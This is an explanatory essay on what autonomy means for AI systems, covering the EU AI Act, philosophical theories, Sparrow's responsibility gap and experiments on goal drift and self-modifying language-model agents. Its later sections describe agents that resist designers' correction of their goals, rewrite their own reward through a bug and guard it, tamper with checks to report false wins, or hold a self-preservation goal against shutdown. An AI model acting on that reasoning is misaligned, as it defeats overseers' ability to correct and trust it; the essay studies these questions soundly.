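The wording comes largely from the OECD, whose member governments revised their definition in 2023. But the OECD mentions autonomy in a separate sentence, noting that AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness. That sentence doesn't exclude any system from the definition. A system that only makes recommendations has "no-action autonomy" on the OECD's action scale, but it can still be an AI system.

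The AI Act moved the phrase "varying levels" into the definition itself, where it looks like a condition. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system must have some autonomy to meet the definition, although "varying levels" could literally include zero. The guidelines rely on the Act's explanatory text, under which a system must have "some degree of independence", and exclude systems that work only with full manual human involvement. A system that needs a person to type in the input still qualifies if it generates the output by itself.

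The condition therefore excludes a crane that moves only as its driver moves the levers. But a chatbot that responds only when asked a question would meet the condition, as would a thermostat. Even a pocket calculator seems to meet it, since the person who enters the sum does not specify the answer. If the calculator and the thermostat fall outside the Act, it is because the Act also requires a system to infer. The Act's explanatory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the guidelines also exclude basic data processing.

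A higher threshold for autonomy would create a loophole. The Act imposes strict duties on many systems that screen job applicants, including some that only recommend candidates to a recruiter. If the Act covered only systems that act without approval, an employer could avoid those duties by having someone click "approve" on every rejection.

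## Self-government: what philosophers mean by autonomy

*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) defines autonomy as governing oneself, guided by desires and considerations that belong to one's authentic self and do not simply come from outside. A coding agent that works all night without approvals has a lot of autonomy on most of the engineers' scales, even if it only follows its user's instructions, but a philosopher would ask whether the goal was the agent's own.

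Autonomy differs from freedom, which concerns whether people can act on their desires. A prisoner has little freedom but may hold convictions that are entirely their own. A hypnotized shopper is free to buy what they want, but the desire came from the hypnotist.

Most accounts of autonomy require both competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that people's desires are really their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous. This limits what anyone can fairly demand of a machine, because a condition that ordinary adults fail can't distinguish them from robots.

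### A will that makes its own law

For Kant, a free will has no outside barriers but still needs a law to guide its decisions, and that law can come only from the will itself. Autonomy is the act of imposing this law on oneself. The law can't depend on what a particular person wants, so Kant concludes that it must be universal, meaning that people should act only on principles they can consistently will everyone to follow. In one of Kant's examples, someone considers borrowing money by falsely promising to repay it. If everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the plan could not work.

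An engineer could program a machine to run a version of that test, rejecting any principle that would defeat itself if everyone acted on it. But the machine would apply the test because an engineer had built it to, so it would still be following someone else's law. A drive of its own wouldn't make it autonomous either, because for Kant a person who merely obeys an appetite isn't self-governing. The agenda that makes a system autonomous for Franklin and Graesser therefore doesn't make it autonomous for Kant.

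Kant was describing moral autonomy, whereas many later philosophers discuss personal autonomy, which people can have in any part of their lives, including their choice of career. Christine Korsgaard connects the two by tracing all obligations to "practical identities", such as being a parent or a member of the moral community. A developer can tell a language model to act as a careful accountant, but that instruction doesn't give the model a point of view from which to reflect on its values, which Korsgaard requires.

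### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's account leaves out the moral law and looks at how a person's desires relate to one another. For Frankfurt, people govern themselves when they act on a desire that they wholeheartedly want to be moved by. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wants the craving to have no power over them fails this condition when they light up, though they may still be autonomous in the rest of their life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that Frankfurt was describing freedom of the will, but writers on autonomy adopted the idea.

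Gerald Dworkin also required people to "identify" with their desires, but the term was ambiguous. If identifying with a desire means acknowledging it as part of oneself, an addict can identify with an addiction. If it means approving of the desire, people aren't autonomous in their faults, though they are often fully responsible for them. Partly in response, Dworkin came to require only that people be able to ask whether they identify with a desire.

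An engineer can easily give a machine roughly the two-level structure Frankfurt describes. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 21 degrees, and a second program checks each evening whether this is worth the cost of the gas and lowers the setting if it isn't. The second program evaluates the thermostat's target, but the heating system hardly seems self-governing, since an engineer wrote both programs.

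People face a similar difficulty. If a craving isn't my own until I endorse it, my endorsement seems to need endorsing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt first replied that a "decisive commitment" ends the series. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction with one's motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This stops the regress because satisfaction isn't a further desire that needs approval. But a thermostat also lacks restlessness and resistance, so it would count as satisfied with its setting. To exclude it, Frankfurt would have to add that only something capable of resisting its motives can be satisfied with them, and his account would then depend mainly on the capacity to resist.

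Others tried to avoid the regress by changing which attitude makes a motive one's own. For Gary Watson, that attitude is a judgment that the action makes sense in terms of one's values. Michael Bratman stresses whether motives fit a person's standing policies about how to act. Bernard Berofsky leaves out identification and equates autonomy with competences, including the ability to choose rationally and think critically. A coding agent probably does best on Berofsky's account, since it can change its plan when a test fails, but it would also need to be able to examine its reasons critically.

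### Where the desires came from

Manipulation is a harder problem than the regress. Someone who grew up in a cult may sincerely endorse obeying its leader, and endorse that endorsement, because the cult shaped their standards as well as their desires. John Christman and Alfred Mele therefore take a person's history into account. Christman holds that autonomy depends partly on how people came to have their desires, and on whether distorting influences affected their reflection. Two people with identical minds could then differ in autonomy if one reached their values by reflection and the other by indoctrination.

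An inspector applying a historical account to a machine would need its training records as well as the finished program. Training changes a language model's weights directly, without offering it reasons that it could consider and reject. That looks more like indoctrination than teaching. However, small children also acquire habits and values before they can assess reasons, and most grow up to be autonomous. A historical account therefore has to permit some influences that bypass reflection and specify which ones.

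Some philosophers, such as Marina Oshana, also require independence from other people's control. If Franklin and Graesser's agent, whose only drive is to do what George tells it, could reflect on this drive and sincerely approved of it, the agent would meet Frankfurt's condition, but Oshana would presumably still deny that it was autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this stricter view would also deny autonomy to people who freely choose a life under someone else's authority, as a nun might, and so seems to reserve the word for ways of life that the philosopher approves of.

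### Leaving the mind out

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set aside the question of whether machines have desires or any other mental states. They require three things of an agent:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

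An ordinary thermostat fails the autonomy condition because it switches only when the temperature changes. But Floridi and Sanders hold that one can judge these conditions only at a stated "level of abstraction", a chosen set of things to observe. They illustrate this with Menace, a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes.

Menace plays noughts and has a matchbox for each of about 300 positions it can face. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for the legal moves, and the operator draws one at random to choose a move. If Menace loses, the operator leaves the drawn beads out of their boxes. After a draw, the operator puts back two beads for each one drawn, and after a win, four. After enough games, Menace stops losing. Suppose the box for the empty board starts with one bead each for the centre, a corner and an edge, so that each has a one in three chance.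 If Menace opens in a corner and wins, four of the six beads are now corner beads, and the chance of a corner opening rises to two in three. If it then opens in a corner and loses, the chance falls to three in five.

| What the observer can see | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board during one game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The boards and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
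| All the games, the beads and Michie's rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Someone who watches a whole tournament sees Menace's way of playing change, but anyone who can also see the beads finds that only the contents of the boxes change, not the rules. Likewise, the heating controller that learns warm-up times would seem adaptable to a householder but not to anyone who had read its formula.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. The agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold defined on what an observer can see, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose a program and a doctor each treat a patient, and one of the patients dies. An observer who sees only what the two did cannot tell which one is human, and on this view both are moral agents. But they separate morality from responsibility, so the program could be the source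 of an evil action without being to blame for it.

They hold that some levels of abstraction serve a given purpose better than others. Even so, their account has the awkward consequence that a company can turn its software into an agent, from the customer's point of view, by hiding the code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Michie could not disclaim responsibility for Menace on this ground, because Menace does not count as an agent at the level where its designer sees it.

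### Making and maintaining oneself

Biologists developed another account that doesn't require reflection, based on self-production. Froese and colleagues call this "constitutive autonomy" to distinguish it from independence in behaviour. A living cell's chemical reactions, for example, build a membrane that holds together the chemicals the reactions need. Varela and Humberto Maturana called this kind of self-production autopoiesis, in which processes keep regenerating the network that produces them and separate the system from its surroundings.

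Varela later proposed a broader class of autonomous systems, whose processes depend on one another in the same circular way but need not physically build anything. Social systems might then qualify. Robots still would not, because their existence doesn't depend on their operation. A robot vacuum cleaner stays intact when it stops working, whereas a cell falls apart.

Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues connect the two kinds of autonomy. In their theory, an autonomous system's organization makes its behaviour possible, and that behaviour helps to maintain the organization. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets this condition because it digests the sugar and uses it to rebuild itself. A thermostat fails it because heating a room does nothing to maintain the thermostat. The theory thus separates two systems that Franklin and Graesser had to put in the same class.

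The exclusion of robots may not be permanent. Varela thought people could in principle make self-producing systems, and chemists have tried to build models of cellular life in the laboratory since the early 1990s. Others simulate such systems on computers, but researchers disagree about whether a simulated cell really produces itself. Mark Bickhard also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on how actively a system contributes to its own persistence.

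The biological account describes a different kind of autonomy from Kant's or Frankfurt's. A bacterium produces itself but cannot consider whether its search for sugar is worthwhile. A machine that could examine and revise its values would have much of what Frankfurt and Christman care about, even if it needed a technician to replace its parts. Similarly, people who depend on a pacemaker are no less autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

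### Whose goals?

Haselager (2005) tried to bring roboticists and philosophers closer together. By autonomy, roboticists usually mean that a machine can handle unpredictable events without help from a designer or an operator. Philosophers object that a robot doesn't choose its goals, because its programmers supply them. Haselager suggested asking instead what makes a goal a system's own, and answered that a robot owns its goals when they arise from a continuing attempt, by its body and control system together, to keep itself stable, which biologists call homeostasis. On this view, a robot that regulates its energy has a goal of its own, even if it isn't free to ignore it, because the robot's success or failure depends on that goal.

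On Haselager's account, Grey Walter's tortoises, which returned to their hutch when their batteries ran low, would come close to owning the goal of recharging. A delivery robot wouldn't own the goal of delivering parcels, since a lost parcel does it no harm. But if its designer let it recharge only after a successful delivery, its survival would depend on delivering parcels, much as a person who needs wages depends on a job. Haselager must either accept that a change to the charging station gave the robot a goal of its own or explain why this kind of dependence doesn't count.

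*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* also addresses whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, and proposes that it should have self-preservation as an overarching goal, as living things do. A designer would still have to build that goal in. The goal would also give the machine a reason to avoid being switched off, which few operators would want.

The usual reply to the objection that a robot's goals come from its designers is that people don't choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave them hunger and fear, and their upbringing gave them much of the rest. If a robot can't own a goal it was given, neither can a person, and the account would not count most adults as autonomous. Haselager can accept this reply, since he does not require goals to be freely chosen. He also sees some promise in using artificial evolution to produce robots' controllers, because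 the programmer then withdraws from designing the behaviour.

Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'*, argues that organisms and artificial creatures still differ in an important way. Evolutionary history can explain why an organism behaves as it does, whereas an artificial creature's behaviour depends on a design that serves researchers' goals. This is true even of artificial evolution, in which a person decides what counts as success, and the robot that sought white triangles did so because researchers wanted one that sought triangles.

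The difference is real, but upbringing makes it less important than Popa suggests. Some parents decide before a child is born that it will be a violinist, and plan its whole education around that. The love of music may still become the child's own. People usually judge this by whether the grown child can reconsider music and give it up, not by whether the parents had a plan. By the same standard, whether a robot could ever reject its goals would matter more than where they came from. Wolfhart Totschnig has argued that a machine could change even its final goals.

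### Reinforcement learners and language models

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Such a system usually has no way to consider whether the reward is worth pursuing, so it lacks the second-order attitudes that Frankfurt requires. It may still be an agent in a weaker sense, since some philosophers require only that an agent own the mechanism that leads to its action, not the reasons for it. A system that strengthens its own links between situations and successful actions could meet that condition.

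McGeer distinguishes the dispositions of objects, such as the fragility of a glass, from the abilities of agents, which include habits and intelligent skills. McGeer has also examined how far this distinction applies to rule-based systems and reinforcement learners. The distinction is useful for a trained system whose weights no longer change. Such a system may perform a task as well as a skilled person, but if it keeps doing the same thing when the task changes, its ability is closer to a habit than to an intelligent skill.

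Language models complicate matters because they can produce reflective text. If asked whether it endorses the goal of being helpful, a model can write several thoughtful paragraphs for and against. This might be enough for Dworkin's later condition, which requires only the ability to raise the question. Frankfurt's condition is more demanding, because the endorsement must concern the motive that produces the action. Researchers could test part of this by having a model assess its instructions and then checking whether it acts differently on the ones it criticized. A positive result would show that the reflection affects behaviour, but it wouldn't satisfy Christman, since the same training may have produced both the goal and the standards by which the model assesses it.

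### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The difference between operating alone and governing oneself matters most when a machine kills someone. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks who is responsible for this war crime, and argues as follows:

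1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. It is wrong to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.
2. The programmers aren't responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
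3. The commanding officer isn't responsible if the machine really chose its own target, because the officer's orders influenced the choice but did not determine it.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment at least make sense. Punishment involves suffering, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering in a way that would move us.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

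An obvious objection to Sparrow is that he shifts from discussing machines that operate without a person to discussing machines that govern themselves. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) warn against mixing these two senses of autonomy and attribute the mistake to the habit of describing robots in human terms.

Sparrow acknowledges the distinction. He says that "autonomous" often means only that a weapon can act without immediate human control, and that such weapons raise no new ethical questions. His argument concerns machines whose actions originate in them and reflect ends that they have in some sense chosen. But step 2 relies partly on learning and unpredictability, which very simple machines can have. In step 3, Sparrow says that unpredictability is not enough to excuse the officer, since an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He excuses the officer because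 the machine "could" have chosen otherwise, and admits that the nature of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious".

The argument therefore requires a machine that is self-governing enough to excuse everyone else but not enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow gives the example of child soldiers. They make real decisions that their commanders don't fully control, yet they don't understand the moral significance of what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) likewise allows that a person could govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, and so not be to blame for the wrong she does. This supports Sparrow's middle category but conflicts with his claim that autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand.

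Child soldiers are also a reason to doubt step 3. International courts have convicted commanders for using children to fight, and few people think the children's capacity to decide excuses the adults. Sparrow concedes in a note that others can share responsibility for an autonomous agent's actions, for instance because they created the circumstances. He maintains that the agent is still the author of its actions, and that this blocks others from being responsible for them. However, the officer in his example chose to send a machine into battle knowing it might decide to kill prisoners. That choice seems a sufficient basis for blaming the officer, even if the machine also made a choice.

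Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. This answers much of Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the person would have consented. It doesn't make them guilty of the machine's decision, any more than volunteering to serve a prison sentence makes someone guilty of the crime. But the victims' families would know who had to answer to them, which is part of what Sparrow says they are owed.

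In a later paper, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow describes the weapons at issue as robots that can select and attack targets without an operator's direct oversight. A loitering munition that dives on radar signals already fits this description. It has no ends of its own choosing that could excuse the officer who launches it, so by Sparrow's reasoning about artillery, that officer is responsible for what it hits.

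## Whether a system that changes its own goals is autonomous

A loitering munition can choose which radar to attack, but it cannot reject the goal of attacking radars. Castelfranchi (1995) distinguished executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set, from motivational autonomy, which requires goals of one's own. Castelfranchi (2011) also called the ability to have one's own goals "goal-autonomy" and described it as the complete or true form of autonomy.

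Most engineers' definitions require only executive autonomy. A driverless taxi, for example, drives itself even though the passenger chooses the destination. Sparrow's argument about killer robots depends on goal autonomy, because he excuses the commanding officer only if the machine's goals are in some sense its own.

Having goals of one's own is different from being able to change them. A person can love music for life without ever having chosen to, and a robot could pick new goals at random every morning.

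### Motivations and borrowed goals

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, base their definition of autonomy on where a system's goals come from. They use a hierarchy:

- An object has certain properties and abilities.
- An agent is an object that serves a goal, which may be someone else's.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with motivations, from which it generates goals.

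Luck and d'Inverno class a cup in a cupboard as an object, but they class it as an agent while someone drinks tea from it, because it then serves the drinker's goal. They consider a thermostat an agent too, but not an autonomous one, because its goal comes from the householder, who wants to be comfortable, decides the room should be at 21 degrees, and sets the thermostat to that temperature. Franklin and Graesser call the thermostat autonomous because its drive operates inside it.

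In this framework, a motivation is a source of action that doesn't derive from any further goal. The householder wants 21 degrees for the sake of comfort, but doesn't want comfort for the sake of anything else. Borrowed goals must therefore originate with something that has motivations. Since a system either has motivations or doesn't, autonomy is a yes-or-no matter here, rather than a matter of degree as on the engineers' scales.

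Luck and d'Inverno's definition is hard to apply because a programmer can install something that looks like a motivation. Suppose a vacuum cleaner has a variable called "tidiness need", which rises with the amount of dust and triggers the goal of cleaning a room when it passes a threshold. The cleaner now seems to generate its own goals. If an ordinary timer started it at much the same hours instead, it would be an agent but not an autonomous one. Luck and d'Inverno could reply that the variable only passes on the programmer's goal, but they would then have to explain why hunger, which evolution produced, is different.

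### Three things that learning can change

People say that a machine "learns" when it changes its behaviour, its subgoals or its final goals. A delivery robot, for example, has a policy π that maps what it observes to what it does, a current subgoal *g*, and a final goal *U*, written as a formula that scores outcomes. At first, *U* gives one point for each delivery.

- **Policy:** π₁ → π₂, while *U* stays the same. The robot learns to avoid the corridor by the canteen at noon.
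- **Subgoal:** *g*₁ → *g*₂, while *U* stays the same. The robot stops trying to reach the lift and looks for a ramp, because the lift is out of order.
- **Final goal:** *U*₁ → *U*₂. The robot stops valuing deliveries and values sorted parcels instead.

If a delivery robot starts spending its mornings in the sorting room, an onlooker can't easily tell whether it has a new final goal or has found that sorted parcels are quicker to deliver. One way to find out is to have someone else sort the parcels. A robot that sorts only to speed up its deliveries will go back to its rounds, while one that values sorting itself will look for more parcels to sort.

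Russell and Norvig's learning criterion requires only a change of policy. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) don't count ordinary learning as a change of policy, because they define a policy as a rule that takes the agent's whole history and returns its next action. In Q-learning, a common method, a system keeps estimates of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The estimates change with experience, but a single rule determines how they change, so the system follows the same policy throughout. Menace's beads changed in the same way while Michie's rules stayed fixed. For Everitt and colleagues, self-modification means replacing the rule itself. A humanoid robot could do this by plugging itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover by driving into a rock and damaging its computer.

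### Agents that invent their own tasks

The learning robot among the seven systems, which invents tasks and practises them, is what researchers call an autotelic agent, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Colas and colleagues surveyed such agents in 2022. In their account, a goal has two parts:

*g* = (*z*, *R*)

Here *z* describes the goal, such as "the red block is on the blue block", and *R* is a reward function that scores how well the agent has achieved it. The agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, scores the attempt with *R*, and adjusts its policy, so nobody has to supply a task or a reward for each session. The policy takes *z* as an input, so the same robot can practise both stacking blocks and opening drawers.

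The agent still needs a way to choose among goals. One common method favours goals with the most learning progress, meaning those on which the agent's success rate is changing fastest. Suppose a robot's success rate at stacking blocks has recently risen from 20% to 50%, and its success rate at opening drawers from 40% to 50%. It always succeeds at pushing a block and never at juggling, so it is making no progress on either. If it picks goals in proportion to progress, it will choose stacking three times in four (0.3 out of 0.4), drawers one time in four, and the other two never. Once its stacking stops improving, it will choose other goals instead.

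An engineer chose learning progress as the robot's aim, but no engineer planned this timetable. The robot constantly changes its tasks and their rewards, but it never changes the rule that selects them. Luck and d'Inverno could treat that rule as a motivation and call the robot autonomous. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, would call its tasks subgoals. Totschnig makes this point about Witkowski and Stathis, who say that an autonomous agent must set its own agenda of goals. They give their agent a fixed order of preferences, which determines the goals it will set.

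Neither a child nor a robot designed only to maximize learning progress chooses to be curious, but the child can come to resist some of that curiosity. The robot has no other goal that could give it a reason to resist, so its drive remains the designer's in a stronger sense.

### Why a rational agent would keep its goals

A robot that could rewrite its final goal might have a good reason not to. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2014) argue that rational agents will protect their final goals, and Totschnig calls this the "finality argument":

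1. A rational agent judges every action by how well it serves its final goal.
2. Replacing that goal is an action, so the agent judges it by the goal it has now.
3. An agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it.
4. So a rational agent will not replace its final goal.

Bostrom imagines an AI whose makers told it to produce paper clips. It becomes far more intelligent than people but keeps its goal, and turns the universe into paper clips.

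Suppose the delivery robot can switch to valuing sorted parcels. If it keeps its present goal, it will make 10 deliveries. If it switches, it will make 2 deliveries and sort 30 parcels. The robot judges both options by its present goal, which counts deliveries but not sorted parcels. Keeping the goal therefore scores 10 and switching scores 2, so the robot doesn't switch.

The result changes if the robot judges each future by the goal it would have in that future. Keeping its current goal still scores 10, but switching now scores 30, so the robot switches. This assumes that a sorted parcel is worth one point, the same as a delivery. If a sorted parcel were worth a fifth of a point, switching would score 6 and the robot would keep its current goal.

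Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in the goal they use to judge the future and in whether they foresee how a switch would change their behaviour. The robot's scores would be as follows:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Foresees its changed behaviour? | Keep | Switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | 10 | 2 | Declines |
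| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either way | 10 | 30 | Switches |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |

The ignorant robot expects to keep making deliveries even if it changes its goal. It has no reason to either change the goal or keep it, so it may change it by accident and end up with 2 deliveries.

A hedonistic agent that can choose any goal has a better option than sorting parcels. Everitt and colleagues let an agent score at most 1 at each step and multiply the scores of later steps by powers of γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the near future counts for more. The highest possible total is

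1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

which is 10 if γ is 0.9. An agent can guarantee this total by adopting the goal "score 1 whatever happens". In one of their examples, an AI that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type in a new goal for itself. It chooses this one, and no longer needs to win at chess. It only has to make sure that nobody changes the goal back.

A realistic agent never makes such a change. If its first policy is optimal for its original goal, every later policy it adopts will be too, at least in the situations it actually reaches. This is because switching to a policy that would do worse in some situation the agent thought possible would lower its expected score on the original goal, so switching could not have been its best action. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, since this doesn't interfere with the goal.

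The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the agent knows what each modification would do to it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrongly specified original goal, for the same reason that the delivery robot declined to switch.

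These agents make it hard to equate autonomy with changing one's goals. The hedonistic chess player changes its final goal on its own, but the new goal is so empty that the change hardly seems like self-government. Even its maker can't talk the realistic agent out of its goal, which makes the agent very independent of others, although it never chose that goal.

### Totschnig's case for revisable goals

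Totschnig reserves the term "full autonomy" for agents that can decide their final goal, and argues that a sufficiently general AI might well have it. One argument for this view is that people sometimes give up a political cause for their family, or the reverse. Defenders of the finality argument reply that such people never had a truly final goal, only a muddle of instincts and social influences. Another argument is that it seems unintelligent to fill the universe with paper clips without ever asking why. Bostrom replies that an AI need not share human ideas of what is absurd. Totschnig thinks both replies have some merit and relies on two other arguments.

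One argument concerns what a goal means. The philosopher Steve Petersen asked whether something shaped like a paper clip is still a paper clip if making it has used up all the paper and everyone who might clip it. An AI with the goal of making paper clips would leave most of the universe alone if it decided the answer was no. An engineer might try to avoid this problem by specifying the clip's exact shape and size, but Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. If an eighteenth-century chemist had left instructions to collect phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, a modern chemist would have to decide what to do about them. An AI that keeps learning would face similar decisions, and its designers could not predict what it would decide.

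Totschnig counts this reinterpretation as full autonomy "for all practical purposes", which seems too generous. Reinterpretation is a sign of goal autonomy only if the agent stops trying to find out what the goal's author meant. A gardener told to "keep the place nice" has to decide what that means, and may understand it better after ten years, but is still trying to do what the owner asked. The case would be different if the gardener used the vagueness of the instruction as an excuse to grow vegetables for competitions.

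The other argument is that a general AI would understand that goals rest on values and that a goal without such a basis is pointless. Totschnig concludes that the AI would adopt only goals that seemed valid according to values it recognized.

This argument doesn't show that understanding would motivate an AI to change its goal. An anthropologist can understand why a community avoids a certain food and still eat it. An AI could likewise understand that people consider its goal baseless and keep pursuing it, because its present goal gives it no reason to stop. Totschnig would answer that such a machine is modelled on today's narrow systems, whose designers fix both the goal and what the systems can learn about. But an AI could know everything people know about values without caring about any of them, and Totschnig doesn't rule this out.

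In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, Dennis (2020) doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. An AI with the fixed final goal of serving humanity might make paper clips until there were enough and then turn to something else. Dennis thinks many people would call this AI fully autonomous, since it would keep adopting and dropping other goals to suit the circumstances. People could perhaps also build fixed values into an AI to limit which goals it adopts, in which case full autonomy and friendliness might be compatible.

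Dennis also rejects the finality argument, but for a different reason than Totschnig. No agent can predict the effects of its actions perfectly, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. An agent might therefore change its own goal by mistake. It might also change its goal deliberately if it didn't always choose the action with the highest expected score, for instance because it had little time or wanted to avoid risk.

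Dennis is right that real machines could change their goals, but changing a goal by mistake is not autonomy. The Mars rover also ends up with a new policy when it hits a rock, and the collision does not make it autonomous. Totschnig needs the stronger claim that an AI could change its goal because it found a reason to.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

The theorem about realistic agents applies to goals written as an exact formula. Language-model agents usually receive their goals in words, as in Totschnig's examples. Researchers have tested whether these agents keep to their assigned goals, and they call a departure over time "goal drift".

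Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of an imaginary investment firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any other messages, told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. News reports and emails from unhappy investors then pushed it towards the opposite goal, without ever ordering it to change. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal. Then

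drift = φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure),

or zero if the result is negative. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% has a drift of 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell significantly when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal. Appeals to the agent's helpfulness, for example towards struggling pension funds, worked better than blunt demands.

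The researchers also tested whether a subgoal could become a final goal. They told agents to pursue profit temporarily, as a means of reducing emissions later. After 16 rounds of profit-seeking, GPT-4o mini often failed to switch back properly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier messages with random text to find out why the agents drifted. The more random text the record contained, the more trouble the agents had returning to their task. Filling the same space with one repeated word had much less effect. The agents therefore seemed to be copying the pattern of their past behaviour rather than losing track of a distant instruction, although most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

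Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) followed up with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of the same kind of pressure, except in GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. Most of the models recovered much more easily when the task was ranking patients in a simulated emergency department.

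In another of their tests, an agent can "drift" without changing its goal. After 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead of profit, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on maximizing profit. They failed because drift in this test means a departure from what the operator wants now.

Long programming tasks produce less drift. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tested coding agents that built browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls. Between 96% and 100% of the agents' work still served the assigned goal. On large tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its original plan fell to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but all of its work still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work was on features approved after the agent wrote its plan. The agent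 changed its subgoals but kept its final goal, as a competent programmer would.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Goal drift in an agent is usually unintentional, but some researchers have given models the means to change their goals deliberately. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write and repeatedly revise their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. In a third of the 54 runs, the model had no assigned aim. A model could test each draft in conversation and stop when it found nothing more to improve.

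Two Claude models stopped in every run, usually after a few versions, while GPT-4o stopped in one of nine runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 versions. At each step, about 30% of the words in the prompt were new, but the edits were often trivial. Between versions 49 and 50, the model mostly replaced adjectives, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", and described the result as a remarkable evolution. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and remained after the revisions. The models were free to choose new values but mostly reworded the ones they had. However, Stroganov measured only the content of the prompts, not whether the models behaved differently.

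In *MicroVerse* (2026), by Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 competed for water in a simulated world. Each had a written identity, with values, moral boundaries and goals, which it could revise when it reflected on its memories. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, of which 27 concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The researchers may have encouraged this apparent self-examination by showing each agent its original and current identities and asking it to decide whether it had changed. How often the agents revised their values also depended partly on how many important memories the researchers required before an agent could reflect. In a short test of three thresholds, with one run each, the agents made five revisions at the lowest and one at the highest.

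A written goal may also have little control over an agent's behaviour. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), a researcher gave GPT-4.1 mini a cautious self-description, replaced it with a decisive one, and let the agent accumulate memories. When the researcher restored the cautious description but kept the memories, the agent still behaved more decisively than it had at the start. The experiment was small, but it suggests that an inspector who reads only an agent's stated goals could miss a change in its behaviour.

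### Autonomy or malfunction?

Much of this drift is clearly malfunction. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) uses the term for at least two different failures. In "commitment drift", the goal no longer appears in the text the model is working from. In "binding drift", the goal is still there, but the model loses track of what it applies to, like a courier who remembers to deliver a parcel but not which one. An agent that copies its own earlier mistakes or forgets what it was doing isn't choosing a new goal.

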